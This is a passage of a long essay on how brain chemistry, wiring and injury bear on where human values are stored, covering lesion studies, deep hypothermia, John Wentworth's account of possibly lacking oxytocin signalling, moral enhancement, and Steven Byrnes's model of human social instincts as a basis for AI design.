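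In people, researchers can block opioid receptors with naltrexone, a drug used to treat addiction. In *Opioids and social bonding* (Inagaki, Ray and colleagues, 2016), 31 volunteers took naltrexone for four days and a placebo for another four, and felt less socially connected on naltrexone. In a later study of 80 people, *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*, participants read loving messages from people close to them. Naltrexone reduced the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Participants also reported feeling somewhat less connected, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the larger study only partly supports the first.

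Other results don't fit the idea that opioids simply make contact pleasant. In *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade*, healthy people found gentle touch about 10% more pleasant after naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. Monkeys given naloxone also seek more grooming. In rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour and blocking opioids increases nursing. Perhaps opioids produce the relief that contact normally brings, so an animal on morphine has less reason to seek contact, while an animal on a blocker keeps seeking it because the relief doesn't come.

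As with the MDMA test of oxytocin, people who feel less connected on naltrexone may still care about others as much as before.

### Temporary settings and lasting changes

The clearest lasting change is that progesterone gives a pregnant mouse extra synapses. The hormones that make male rodents more likely to attack pups later in life probably change structure too, although researchers know less about how. Oestradiol is harder to classify because its measured effects on galanin neurons are temporary, but without its receptor, pregnancy doesn't lastingly improve care.

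Prolactin looks like a temporary setting in fathers, since it can bring out care within an hour and lowering it quickly makes care worse. Opioid blockers probably also act as temporary settings, at least for how connected people feel. A single dose of testosterone doesn't seem to change men's generosity or fairness, even temporarily.

A complete map of a mouse's synapses a month after she gave birth would include the connections that progesterone added. A similar map of a rat father would not be enough to predict whether he would avoid pups or crouch over them, because that also depends on his prolactin.

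## What brain injury and halted brain activity show about wiring

If wiring stores a person's values, destroying the relevant connections should permanently abolish a value, and values should survive anything that leaves the connections intact. Brain injuries test the first prediction. Operations in which surgeons stop a patient's circulation, and often most of the brain's electrical activity, test the second. The results are good evidence that values depend on lasting structures in the brain, but wiring is only one of them.

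### Moral judgement after frontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood, four by burst aneurysms and two by tumour surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and their everyday mood was normal, but their skin no longer sweated normally when they saw disturbing pictures. A psychologist judged from interviews and relatives' reports that five of the six had severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth was less affected.

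The team gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to these patients, 12 healthy people, and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere. The vmPFC patients answered much like the others when a scenario had no moral content or when the harm was indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar. They differed on 13 scenarios in which helping several people meant directly harming someone, such as smothering a baby to save a group. In each of these, a larger share of the vmPFC patients approved of the action than in either comparison group. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy people, so if half of healthy people approved of some action, about 82% of the patients would. This estimate is rough because there were only six patients, and the difference from the healthy group was barely statistically significant.

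Eight other scenarios involved direct harm with little to justify it, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of raising it. All six patients rejected the harmful act in all eight. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit rules, some against harming people and others for saving as many as possible. On this reading, the injury spared the principles they endorsed but weakened their aversion to causing harm.

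Citalopram shifted healthy people's answers to this kind of dilemma in the opposite direction. A useful test would be to give the drug to people with vmPFC damage. If it didn't affect their answers, serotonin would probably be changing the strength of a reaction that depends on the vmPFC. If it shifted their answers as usual, the reaction must also have some other source.

Lost emotion can't be the whole explanation, though. In the ultimatum game, people with vmPFC damage reject more unfair offers than other people do, which costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* says that a simple change in emotional responsiveness is unlikely to explain both results, and notes that the game had real consequences while the dilemmas had none. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal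 and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and overlook what the person intended.

The location of the damage matters. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave similar dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several, and they showed more arousal in response to the dilemmas.

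### Working for a stranger

Answers to dilemmas are a poor measure of motivation. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, came closer to measuring it with a task like the one that Parkinson's patients did on and off medication. People could squeeze a handle to earn money for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The study compared 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 with none, an unusually large sample for such a rare injury.

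The vmPFC patients earned about 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did, and about 24% less than people with damage elsewhere in the brain. They also squeezed less hard when the money was for the stranger. When it was for themselves, they earned about as much as the other groups, so general apathy can't explain the difference. Willingness to help fell most in people with damage to one part of the vmPFC's inner surface. Damage to a nearby outer part was associated with relatively more willingness to help.

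In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment designed to arouse empathy. In Lockwood's task, though, the other person was a stranger, and someone who won't squeeze a handle for a stranger may still do it for his daughter. It would be easy to run the same task with a relative as the recipient.

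### Damage in infancy

People who injure their prefrontal cortex as adults have already had decades to learn right from wrong. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people who were injured before they could learn it. A vehicle ran over one, a woman, when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other, a man, when he was three months old. Researchers examined them when they were 20 and 23.

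Both had grown up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and both did well on most tests of intelligence and memory. But they stole, lied, assaulted people and showed no guilt. Each had a child and failed to look after it properly. Psychiatric drugs didn't help the woman, though nobody knows whether her brain's chemistry was abnormal to begin with.

People who suffer similar injuries as adults rarely steal or attack anyone, and they can still say what the rules are. The two people injured as infants had trouble even stating the rules. When researchers asked them about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might.

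This contrast is some of the best evidence about the region's role. If moral principles were stored entirely in the damaged tissue, adults should lose them too, but they don't. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to help people learn moral principles, which are then stored at least partly elsewhere. In adults, it still helps turn those principles into decent behaviour.

Voles show the reverse pattern. Animals that never had oxytocin receptors formed bonds, while adults given a drug that blocks those receptors often didn't. A developing brain can apparently compensate for a missing receptor more easily than for missing prefrontal cortex.

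Two patients are a small sample, and a child who is constantly in trouble also misses many chances to learn from friends and teachers. In a later group of seven people with early prefrontal damage, five showed the expected social problems without broader cognitive ones, one had both, and one had no significant impairment. So early damage doesn't always prevent people from learning to behave well.

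People with early damage behave in ways that resemble psychopathy, but most psychopaths have no such injury. Their brains look entirely normal on ordinary scans, according to Daniel Tranel, a professor of neurology and psychology quoted in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*. Those scans can't show whether the cause is subtler differences in wiring, unusual chemistry or both.

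### Dementia and scattered injuries

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. In the behavioural variant, people who have been considerate all their lives can become callous, and some break the law. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several studies in which these patients, like those with vmPFC damage, were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save others. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* (2021) recounts the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and unreliable after an 1848 accident damaged both his frontal lobes.

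Patients' knowledge of right and wrong depends on how far the damage extends. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (2024) reports that injuries confined to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, leave knowledge of social norms intact. Patients with these injuries understand the rules of a task but have trouble changing their behaviour when it stops being rewarded or starts being punished. Dementia often spreads well beyond this region, so a patient who shoplifts may no longer care about the rule against stealing, no longer understand it, or be unable to resist the impulse.

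Injuries to many other parts of the brain can also change how people treat others. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after a localised brain injury. Of these injuries, 23 were in the frontal lobes and 22 in the temporal lobes, and no single region accounted for most of them.

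To look for a common network, the team located each injury on a map of brain areas that tend to be active together in 1,000 healthy people. The injuries fell into two groups, with 47 linked to the vmPFC and related areas and 14 linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, another part of the frontal lobes. The vmPFC group included 25 of the 30 people who had committed crimes, but it was also much larger. About 53% of the vmPFC group had committed a crime, compared with 36% of the anterior cingulate group.

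This method, called lesion network mapping, is in dispute. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* and found that even randomly generated injuries produce much the same network, because every analysis uses the same kind of reference map (VU Amsterdam, 2026, *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders*). Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of the method's leading users, reply that researchers can solve this by comparing the injuries with others that cause different symptoms (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Miller and colleagues made that comparison, using 716 other injuries, but van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix the underlying flaw.

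Even if the method works, areas that are active together needn't be directly connected, so the networks aren't wiring diagrams. The cases also can't show how often an injury leads to aggression, because the team selected people who had become aggressive. Most of the aggression was impulsive in the reports that gave enough detail, and someone who hits his brother in a rage and regrets it may care about him as much as before.

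*Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes another study, by Kletenik and colleagues, of 17 people whose injuries were associated with crime. The researchers found damage to several bundles of long-distance fibres, including one that links the frontal and temporal lobes. This comes closer to testing wiring, because cutting a fibre can leave the receptors at either end in place. But some of the brain's long fibres carry neuromodulators, so a cut can also change the chemistry of distant regions.

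### What losing a part can show

Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues (2022), in *Causal mapping of human brain function*, point out that injuries allow causal conclusions that scans of healthy brains don't. If people with vmPFC damage work less for others, the vmPFC probably made them work more before the injury. But it didn't necessarily store their concern for others, just as a broken projector bulb darkens the screen without erasing the film.

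The vmPFC might store how much other people matter, scale that concern, or pass it on to the systems that produce action. Lockwood's results fit all three. The permanence of the damage doesn't show which is right, because losing the connection to those systems would be as permanent as losing the stored values. The best argument that patients lose more than the ability to act on their concern is that several signs of concern weaken together. People with vmPFC damage do less for others, react less to disturbing pictures and, according to their relatives, feel less guilt. If they had only lost the ability to act on their concern, we'd expect them to be upset about it.

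Injuries also don't separate wiring from chemistry. A burst aneurysm destroys whole neurons, including their connections, receptors and any peptides they contain. The vmPFC also sends fibres to the basal forebrain and brainstem, which contain many of the neurons that release neuromodulators, so damaging it could alter when those chemicals are released. Nearly all the evidence from injuries is therefore compatible with the view that values live in the receptor map.

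Experiments with drugs face the same objection. When an oxytocin blocker stops a vole from bonding, this suggests that the vole needed working oxytocin receptors to form the bond, but the bond itself need not consist of oxytocin signaling. Adding a chemical shows even less. Citalopram made people demand more money to shock a stranger, which shows that serotonin can affect this choice, but not that people's ordinary reluctance to hurt strangers depends on it.

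But drugs have one big advantage over injuries because their effects wear off. Researchers can therefore check whether a concern returns without relearning, as the willingness to help others seemed to in Parkinson's patients who went back on levodopa. They can rarely run this test after an injury, because they can't restore the lost tissue.

### When the brain goes quiet

Surgeons repairing the aorta, the body's main artery, sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, which can halt the brain's electrical activity. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) argue that the brain doesn't need ongoing electrical activity to keep long-term memories, since patients still have their memories after these operations. The same argument seems to work for values. If a woman's brain activity stops during surgery and she is still devoted to her brother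 afterwards, something other than electrical activity must have preserved her devotion.

Deep cooling doesn't always stop the brain's electrical activity completely. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* gives 17.5°C as the average temperature at which electrodes on the scalp stop detecting activity. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88% of patients still have detectable activity at 20°C, and that patients must be cooled to about 12.7°C for more than 95% of them to reach silence. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), only nine of 36 patients produced usable recordings, and three of those nine had slow brain waves while their circulation was stopped. Deep anaesthesia is an even weaker example of halted activity, because it usually changes the brain's activity without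 stopping it.

The argument depends only on brain activity fully stopping in some patients, and there are probably plenty of them. It's harder to find good evidence that their values survive. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a study in which patients who had circulatory arrest had a similar life expectancy and quality of life to people who had heart surgery without it. About three-quarters of the circulatory arrest patients had been cooled to 20°C or below. *Optimization of Hypothermic Protocols for Neurocognitive Preservation in Aortic Arch Surgery* (2024) describes a trial that used tests of thinking and memory to compare deep with milder cooling. Neither study measured what patients cared about. Families would have noticed if patients regularly woke up indifferent to them, but they could easily have missed a slight shift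 in priorities.

The argument is fairly strong evidence that long-term values don't consist of ongoing electrical activity. It doesn't show that the connectome in particular stores them, because other things survive the operation too. Receptors stay in place, neurons keep their stores of peptides, and the chemical marks that control which genes are active can also last. Once the brain warms up, these could restore a person's usual levels of each neuromodulator.

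The argument doesn't show that neuromodulators disappear during the operation. Surgeons usually limit circulatory arrest at these temperatures to about 20 or 30 minutes. At normal body temperature, oxytocin in the fluid around the brain has a half-life of about that long, and cold slows the enzymes that break it down. Some of the oxytocin present at the start could therefore remain at the end, although its release would have been badly disrupted.

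Cooling might even remove part of the wiring temporarily. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which the spines that carry many synapses disappeared from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and reappeared in the same places after rewarming. Nobody knows whether this happens during surgery. If it does, something other than the spines must store their locations, and a map of the synapses made at the coldest point would miss some that later return.

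### What neuroscientists think stores memory

Most neuroscientists still think that synapses store memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive proof was missing. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 who had published on how the brain stores memories. Their main results were:

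| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone, in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that an ideally preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median 41% |
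| How likely is it that a working emulation with the animal's memories could be made from its preserved brain, using recordings only from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is it if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells? | Median 62% |

The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require information about at least some individual molecules. Many of those who chose wiring as the main store, then, apparently didn't think a map of connections would be enough. The last two answers suggest they expected recordings of living cells to add information that structure alone doesn't provide.

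Only about 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists responded, so the results may not represent the field. The specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories from a preserved brain (a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the others), but that difference could be due to chance.

Even if every neuroscientist agreed about memory, that wouldn't settle where values are stored. The survey's examples of memories included a password and the route through a maze, and someone can remember a password without caring about it. The forum post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* goes further than the survey by treating its results as evidence that preservation could keep a person's identity intact. That would follow only if whatever stores memories also stores what makes people care.

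Koenigs's study of six patients suggests that people can know what is right and still lose their concern for others. Four of the patients had normal scores for general memory, and all six knew that it was wrong to abandon a baby, yet their relatives described a loss of empathy and guilt. A woman's concern for her brother includes a memory of who he is, and the survey provides useful evidence about how her brain stores that memory. How much he matters to her might depend on other synapses, on the density of certain receptors or on how easily particular neurons fire, and the survey had no questions about these possibilities.

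## Whether a chemical change alters values or only their strength

A man who starts visiting casinos after taking a new drug may have come to value gambling, or the drug may have weakened his resistance to a temptation he always felt. His behavior would look much the same in either case, but only the first is clearly a change in his values. To tell such cases apart, it can help to ask whether the change reverses once the chemical is gone, whether it appears in many situations, and whether the person endorses it afterwards.

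### Three tests

If a change disappears when the chemical returns to its old level, without any relearning, the chemical was probably scaling a value that the brain stores in some other way. If the change stays, something more lasting has changed too. This test is better evidence about where a value is stored than about whether two people's values differ, because some chemical levels never return to where they were. A person whose serotonin stayed unusually high for forty years might have different priorities throughout. Because that difference would last, it would count as a difference in values, even if a drug could undo it in an afternoon.

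The second test is how widely the change affects a person's behavior and feelings. A woman who cares about her brother answers his calls, worries about his health and resents people who insult him. A drug that made her more generous to him in one laboratory game, and changed nothing else, probably wouldn't have changed how much she valued him. Very wide changes are ambiguous, because exhaustion can dull a person's interest in everything. The best sign of a new value is a change in how someone responds to one particular person or thing across many situations.

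Endorsement is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the chemical may also have changed the person's judgment. Someone who has come to love gambling may also approve of loving it. It helps to ask people whether they endorse the value before the change, during it and, if it wears off, afterwards. A person can also have a value without endorsing it, so regret doesn't prove that they never held it.

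### Gambling, parenthood and citalopram

| Case | Reverses when the chemical goes? | Reaches many situations? | Endorsed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling on a dopamine agonist | Often, but not always | Usually a few activities | Probably not, but the evidence is poor |
| A new parent's attachment | No | Yes | Usually |
| One dose of citalopram | Probably | Several laboratory tasks | Unknown |

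Many Parkinson's patients who develop a gambling problem while taking dopamine agonists recover from it after stopping the drug, but others still have gambling symptoms a year or more later. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most types of impulse control problems were more common among people taking agonists than among people who had stopped. Doctors often stop agonists because of these problems, so the people who had stopped were probably at higher risk to begin with, which makes the difference somewhat more convincing.

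A cleaner reversal test is hard to run because patients need the drugs. Lu, Xun and Wang, in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, describe a patient whose tremor and unsteady walking returned after an agonist was stopped. The doctors added two other medicines, including selegiline, which slows the breakdown of dopamine, so stopping the agonist didn't end all treatment that affects dopamine.

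The gambling also seems to build on existing traits. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* compared 32 patients who had these compulsions with 32 who didn't but were on similar doses of medication. The first group more often said they had sought novelty and excitement before they fell ill, although people who gamble now may remember themselves as more adventurous than they were.

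It's hard to say whether patients endorse the gambling. Witt and colleagues define an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an impulse, temptation or drive to do something harmful. That definition nearly guarantees that patients will seem to be acting against their own wishes, since someone who gambled happily and within their means wouldn't be diagnosed. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a study in which few patients mentioned the problem until an interviewer asked. The others may have been ashamed or may not have thought anything was wrong. Recovered patients would be the best people to ask, because they have lived both with and without the disorder.

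A new parent's attachment to their child is a much clearer change in values. It outlasts the hormones of pregnancy, and it affects how parents sleep, what they spend money on and what frightens them. Most parents would presumably refuse a pill that removed it.

When a dose of citalopram made people demand more money to give shocks, it came closer to changing the strength of their values than the values themselves. Siegel and Crockett write of "pharmacological manipulation of ethical values", which seems too strong for an effect that presumably fades as the drug leaves the body. If the same shift lasted for decades, the phrase would be reasonable, because the person would have different priorities.

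### A man who may lack oxytocin signalling

In all three cases, the person had one set of motives and then acquired another. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks his chemistry has been different all his life. In November 2025 he reported that he probably can't feel companionate love, the sense of deep connection many people have with partners and family.

Wentworth had been puzzled that people he knew seemed happy in relationships that looked bad to him. A reader suggested that he might be missing the feeling that made those relationships worthwhile, and described how love felt physically. Wentworth does get crushes, but he didn't recognise the description. The reader's suggestion also fitted his past. He hadn't reacted in the usual way when pets died, and he had wanted to get away from his parents unusually early. His partner of ten years had sometimes suggested that he didn't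 feel love as other people do.

He then had his genome sequenced and found that one of his two copies of the oxytocin receptor gene was missing a single letter of DNA near the start. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so the missing letter scrambles nearly all of the protein after that point, and that copy almost certainly doesn't work. But one good copy might produce half the usual number of receptors or more, which is often enough.

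It is unclear whether Wentworth's other copy of the gene works. He also has several substitutions, places where one DNA letter replaces another, and software predicted that a couple of them would damage the receptor. Standard sequencing reads DNA in short pieces and couldn't show which copy they were on. He had his parents sequenced to find out. One parent had the deletion, but both had the substitutions, so he still couldn't tell. The substitutions might be on the copy with the deletion, which would leave him with one working copy.

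A commenter pointed out that if both parents have these variants and both feel companionate love, the variants probably don't disable the receptor. The family pattern strengthens this point. Suppose Wentworth has a damaging substitution only on his second copy, which he inherited from the parent without the deletion. The parent with the deletion also has the substitution, and since it isn't on the copy Wentworth inherited from them, it is almost certainly on their other copy. That parent would then have the same two broken copies as Wentworth. If that parent feels companionate love, either Wentworth's second copy works well enough or people can feel such love without the receptor.

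Wentworth is fairly confident that his oxytocin signalling is very weak or absent, but he acknowledges that the genetic evidence isn't conclusive and that he is relying partly on his own experience. He tried an oxytocin spray with other people and none of them noticed anything, so this is weak evidence about his receptors. Even if both copies of his oxytocin receptor gene are broken, that might not explain his experience, since voles without the receptor still form pair bonds. Sequencing longer stretches of his DNA could settle the genetic question, and one commenter estimated that sequencing the relevant region would cost about $15.

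This is one man's account of a feeling he believes he has never had, and he found the mutation after he had begun to suspect the cause. He may well not feel companionate love, but for a different reason than the one he suspects.

### The button

In *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, Wentworth (2025) imagines a button that would give him normal oxytocin receptors. He would regard it much as he regards a syringe of heroin, though many people assume that anyone in his position would want to feel love. He says it might be interesting to try, but he thinks oxytocin, like heroin, often gives people a powerful new thing to pursue, and their old values suffer.

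Wentworth has two main reasons for thinking so. Love is typically the strongest single part of a person's values, and most people can get it fairly easily, at least compared with building a successful company or advancing a field of research. A person who can be happy through love has less reason to attempt anything harder. He doesn't want other people to switch off their oxytocin, because he expects this would leave them depressed and thinks losing love is very different from never having had it.

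One commenter replied that the button wouldn't change Wentworth's values. Someone who had never felt joy would still value good experiences, and their values would already include a variable for joy, stuck at zero. On this view, Wentworth already wants what love would give him but doesn't know what he is missing.

This reply is partly right, because a general wish for good experiences could well make Wentworth enjoy love once he felt it. But heroin also feels good, so the same argument would imply that taking heroin leaves a person's values unchanged. The commenter's answer was that heroin destroys too much of what people already care about, but Wentworth has the same worry about love. Someone who falls in love also becomes attached to a particular person and may make sacrifices for them that bring no pleasure. Pressing the button would probably lead Wentworth to form such new values, even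 if his wish for good experiences stayed the same.

Other replies disputed Wentworth's picture of love. One parent of a nine-month-old said they had to compromise on other goals but cared about them as much as before. Another reader described the feeling as mild and pleasant, nothing like a craving. A third compared Wentworth to someone who refuses a pill that makes exercise enjoyable because some athletes injure themselves. The evidence in these replies is anecdotal, but so are most of Wentworth's examples, and his comparison with heroin depends on how often love displaces other values. It is easy to find people who love their families and also work obsessively.

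Another reply was that Wentworth can't know whether love conflicts with his values, because he doesn't know what it is like. That is a good reason for him to be uncertain, but he can still observe what people in love do. He could sensibly refuse to press the button even if, after pressing it, he would be glad he had.

Wentworth seems to accept that someone whose values a drug has changed might be glad of it. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he defines values roughly as whatever a person yearns for when imagining it, and in the discussion of that post he says that drugs can already overwrite people's values. People usually want to avoid this beforehand, but once it has happened, he sees "no particular reason to undo it" from their own point of view. If so, endorsement can't settle which set of values is better, because each version of the person would prefer its own.

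That conclusion depends on his definition. One commenter endorses helping sick friends but feels no yearning at the thought of buying their groceries. If principles like this count as values, some values could survive a chemical change and give the person a reason to reverse it. Many people addicted to heroin want to stop, which suggests that the drug hasn't replaced everything they care about.

### Whether a drug could make someone better

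Philosophers have argued about a similar question under the name of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend drugs that would strengthen people's motivation to do what they already think is right. For example, someone might believe they ought to help the global poor but feel too little sympathy to give money. A drug that increased their sympathy could improve them by strengthening a motive, without giving them any new principles, and they would have endorsed the change in advance.

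John Harris doubts that drugs could be so selective. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people we love is part of morality, and that a drug that weakened bad aversions might weaken that one too. He also thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct better than drugs can. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he adds that being good means choosing for reasons, and that kind impulses aren't enough.

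Persson and Savulescu agree that people need sound judgement as well as sympathy, so their remaining disagreement with Harris is partly about what drugs can do. Current evidence favours Harris, because nobody has shown that a drug can strengthen only the motives a person endorses. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) suggests that people would benefit more from better control over when they feel empathy than from more empathy, because empathy can exhaust trauma counsellors and draw people towards one identifiable victim when they could help many others.

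Preventing bad behaviour doesn't necessarily improve a person's values. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that someone who becomes unable to act on immoral motives may still have them.

### Which state to copy

Anyone who wanted to copy a person's values into a machine would have to decide which of the person's states to copy. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* proposes that an AI trying to learn human values should treat them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how good different situations are. But those estimates may change when the person is hungry, exhausted or on medication.

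An obvious choice is to copy the person's natural, unmedicated state. *Normal Human Variation* argues that natural serotonin levels have no special authority, because evolution didn't set them to make people good and they vary over the day. They also depend on diet. Farmed chickpeas contain more tryptophan, the raw material for serotonin, than wild ones, and some researchers think early farmers unknowingly selected them for their effects. But these points are about which level is best. Someone making a copy may only want it to be faithful, and a copy of the person's usual state has a better claim to being faithful than a copy of an unusual one.

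But illness can make a person's usual state hard to identify. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that people with Parkinson's are generally described as cautious, punctual and inflexible. If losing dopamine made a man cautious years before his diagnosis, his family might see caution as his real character. A drug that made him more adventurous could be distorting his values or restoring them.

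Averaging the states doesn't avoid the choice between them. In the shock experiment, people on the placebo typically wanted 44p to give a stranger one shock, and people on citalopram wanted 73p. Suppose one woman's price is 44p without the drug and 73p with it. She would accept an offer of 50p without the drug but refuse it on citalopram. A copy of her that used the average, 58.5p, would also refuse, so for this offer averaging gives the same result as copying her medicated state.

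A better copy would record how her priorities change from one state to another. It would still need a rule for decisions that can't wait, such as whether to sign a contract she wants in one state but would regret in another. One reasonable rule is to give more weight to the judgement of someone who has known both states and isn't currently strongly influenced by either. A recovered gambler may be able to judge this way. A parent usually can't, because the attachment doesn't wear off, and neither can Wentworth unless he presses the button.

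## Copying human social instincts into AI

Someone who wanted an AI to care about people could copy the drives that make people care, which would avoid having to choose which of a person's states to copy. Steven Byrnes has been working out how to do roughly this in an AI that learns much as a brain does. In his theory, the same fixed circuits can produce kindness or cruelty, depending on a few quickly changing variables.

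### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and his *Two subsystems* says it makes up more than 90% of the brain. He thinks it starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail. These circuits make pain unpleasant and food pleasant to a hungry person, and supply the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

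In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone cites some evidence for this division. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had to build many specific drives there but only a general learning machine elsewhere. But those regions also run the body, which might need many cell types too. The mouse neurons for parental care are more direct evidence. Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that small groups of hypothalamic neurons like these clearly can produce innate social reactions.

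The division raises the puzzle of how the brain triggers social rewards. Suppose a woman feels a rush of pleasure when she hears that a colleague she admires has praised her work. In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem produces that reward, but it has no concept of a colleague or of praise. She learned those concepts, and her genes can't have specified which neurons would represent them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called a more general version of this puzzle the symbol grounding problem.

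### Connecting innate reactions to learned concepts

Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which can pick out a skittering shape or a face without any understanding of spiders or people. A skittering shape makes the body alert. Other neurons, which he calls short-term predictors and places mainly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which activity in the cortex tends to come with that reaction. Eventually the thought of a spider is enough to trigger the reaction, so a man can shudder when someone tells him there is a spider behind his chair.

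The predictors also have to affect the reward, as Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025). If the man felt bad only while looking at a spider, he could close his eyes and feel better, and he would learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. Because the predictors keep the bad feeling going for as long as he believes the spider is there, he has a reason to deal with it. Similarly, a friend's illness can upset him even if the friend lives abroad.

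Other people's feelings are harder to detect. A woman whose boss bullies her will learn to feel stressed when the boss approaches, but her Steering Subsystem can't use that reaction to detect whether the boss is stressed. Byrnes proposes a second kind of predictor, which takes its input from the parts of the cortex that represent feelings. It learns only while she is attending to her own body, so it learns to associate the idea of stress with real stress.

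When she looks at her boss, her brainstem withdraws attention from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that moment, her cortex represents the feelings she associates with the boss, and the predictor responds to those instead. The predictor has to stop learning while this happens, because otherwise it would register an error whenever the boss was stressed and she wasn't, and it would gradually learn to ignore other people's feelings.

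In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the basic predictors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads others' feelings. He considers the particular social drives he builds from these parts much more speculative.

### One circuit for compassion and spite

The best developed of those drives is what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. He presents it in diagrams and doesn't write an equation, but a simple reading of the diagrams is:

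reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × other person's perceived pleasure

Arousal here means a brief jump in alertness when someone notices or thinks of another person, and it reflects how much seems to be at stake. The friend-or-enemy setting is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Perceived pleasure is negative if the other person seems to be suffering.

Suppose arousal is 1 and the other person's perceived pleasure is 0.8. With a setting of +0.5, the reward is +0.4, so their happiness feels good. For an enemy, with a setting of −0.5, the reward is −0.4, so the same happiness feels bad. If the enemy then suffers and their perceived pleasure falls to −0.8, the reward is +0.4. Changing this one state variable turns compassion into spite without any change to the wiring.

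Arousal affects only the size of the reward. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss who both count as friends, although much more depends on the boss's mood. If arousal is 0.25 for the neighbour and 1 for the boss, the same pleasure gives a reward of 0.1 from the neighbour and 0.4 from the boss. Multiplying pleasure by arousal is probably too simple, though, because Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

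He also uses this circuit to explain why people want others to like them. The circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want them to feel pleased when they think of you. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
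|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

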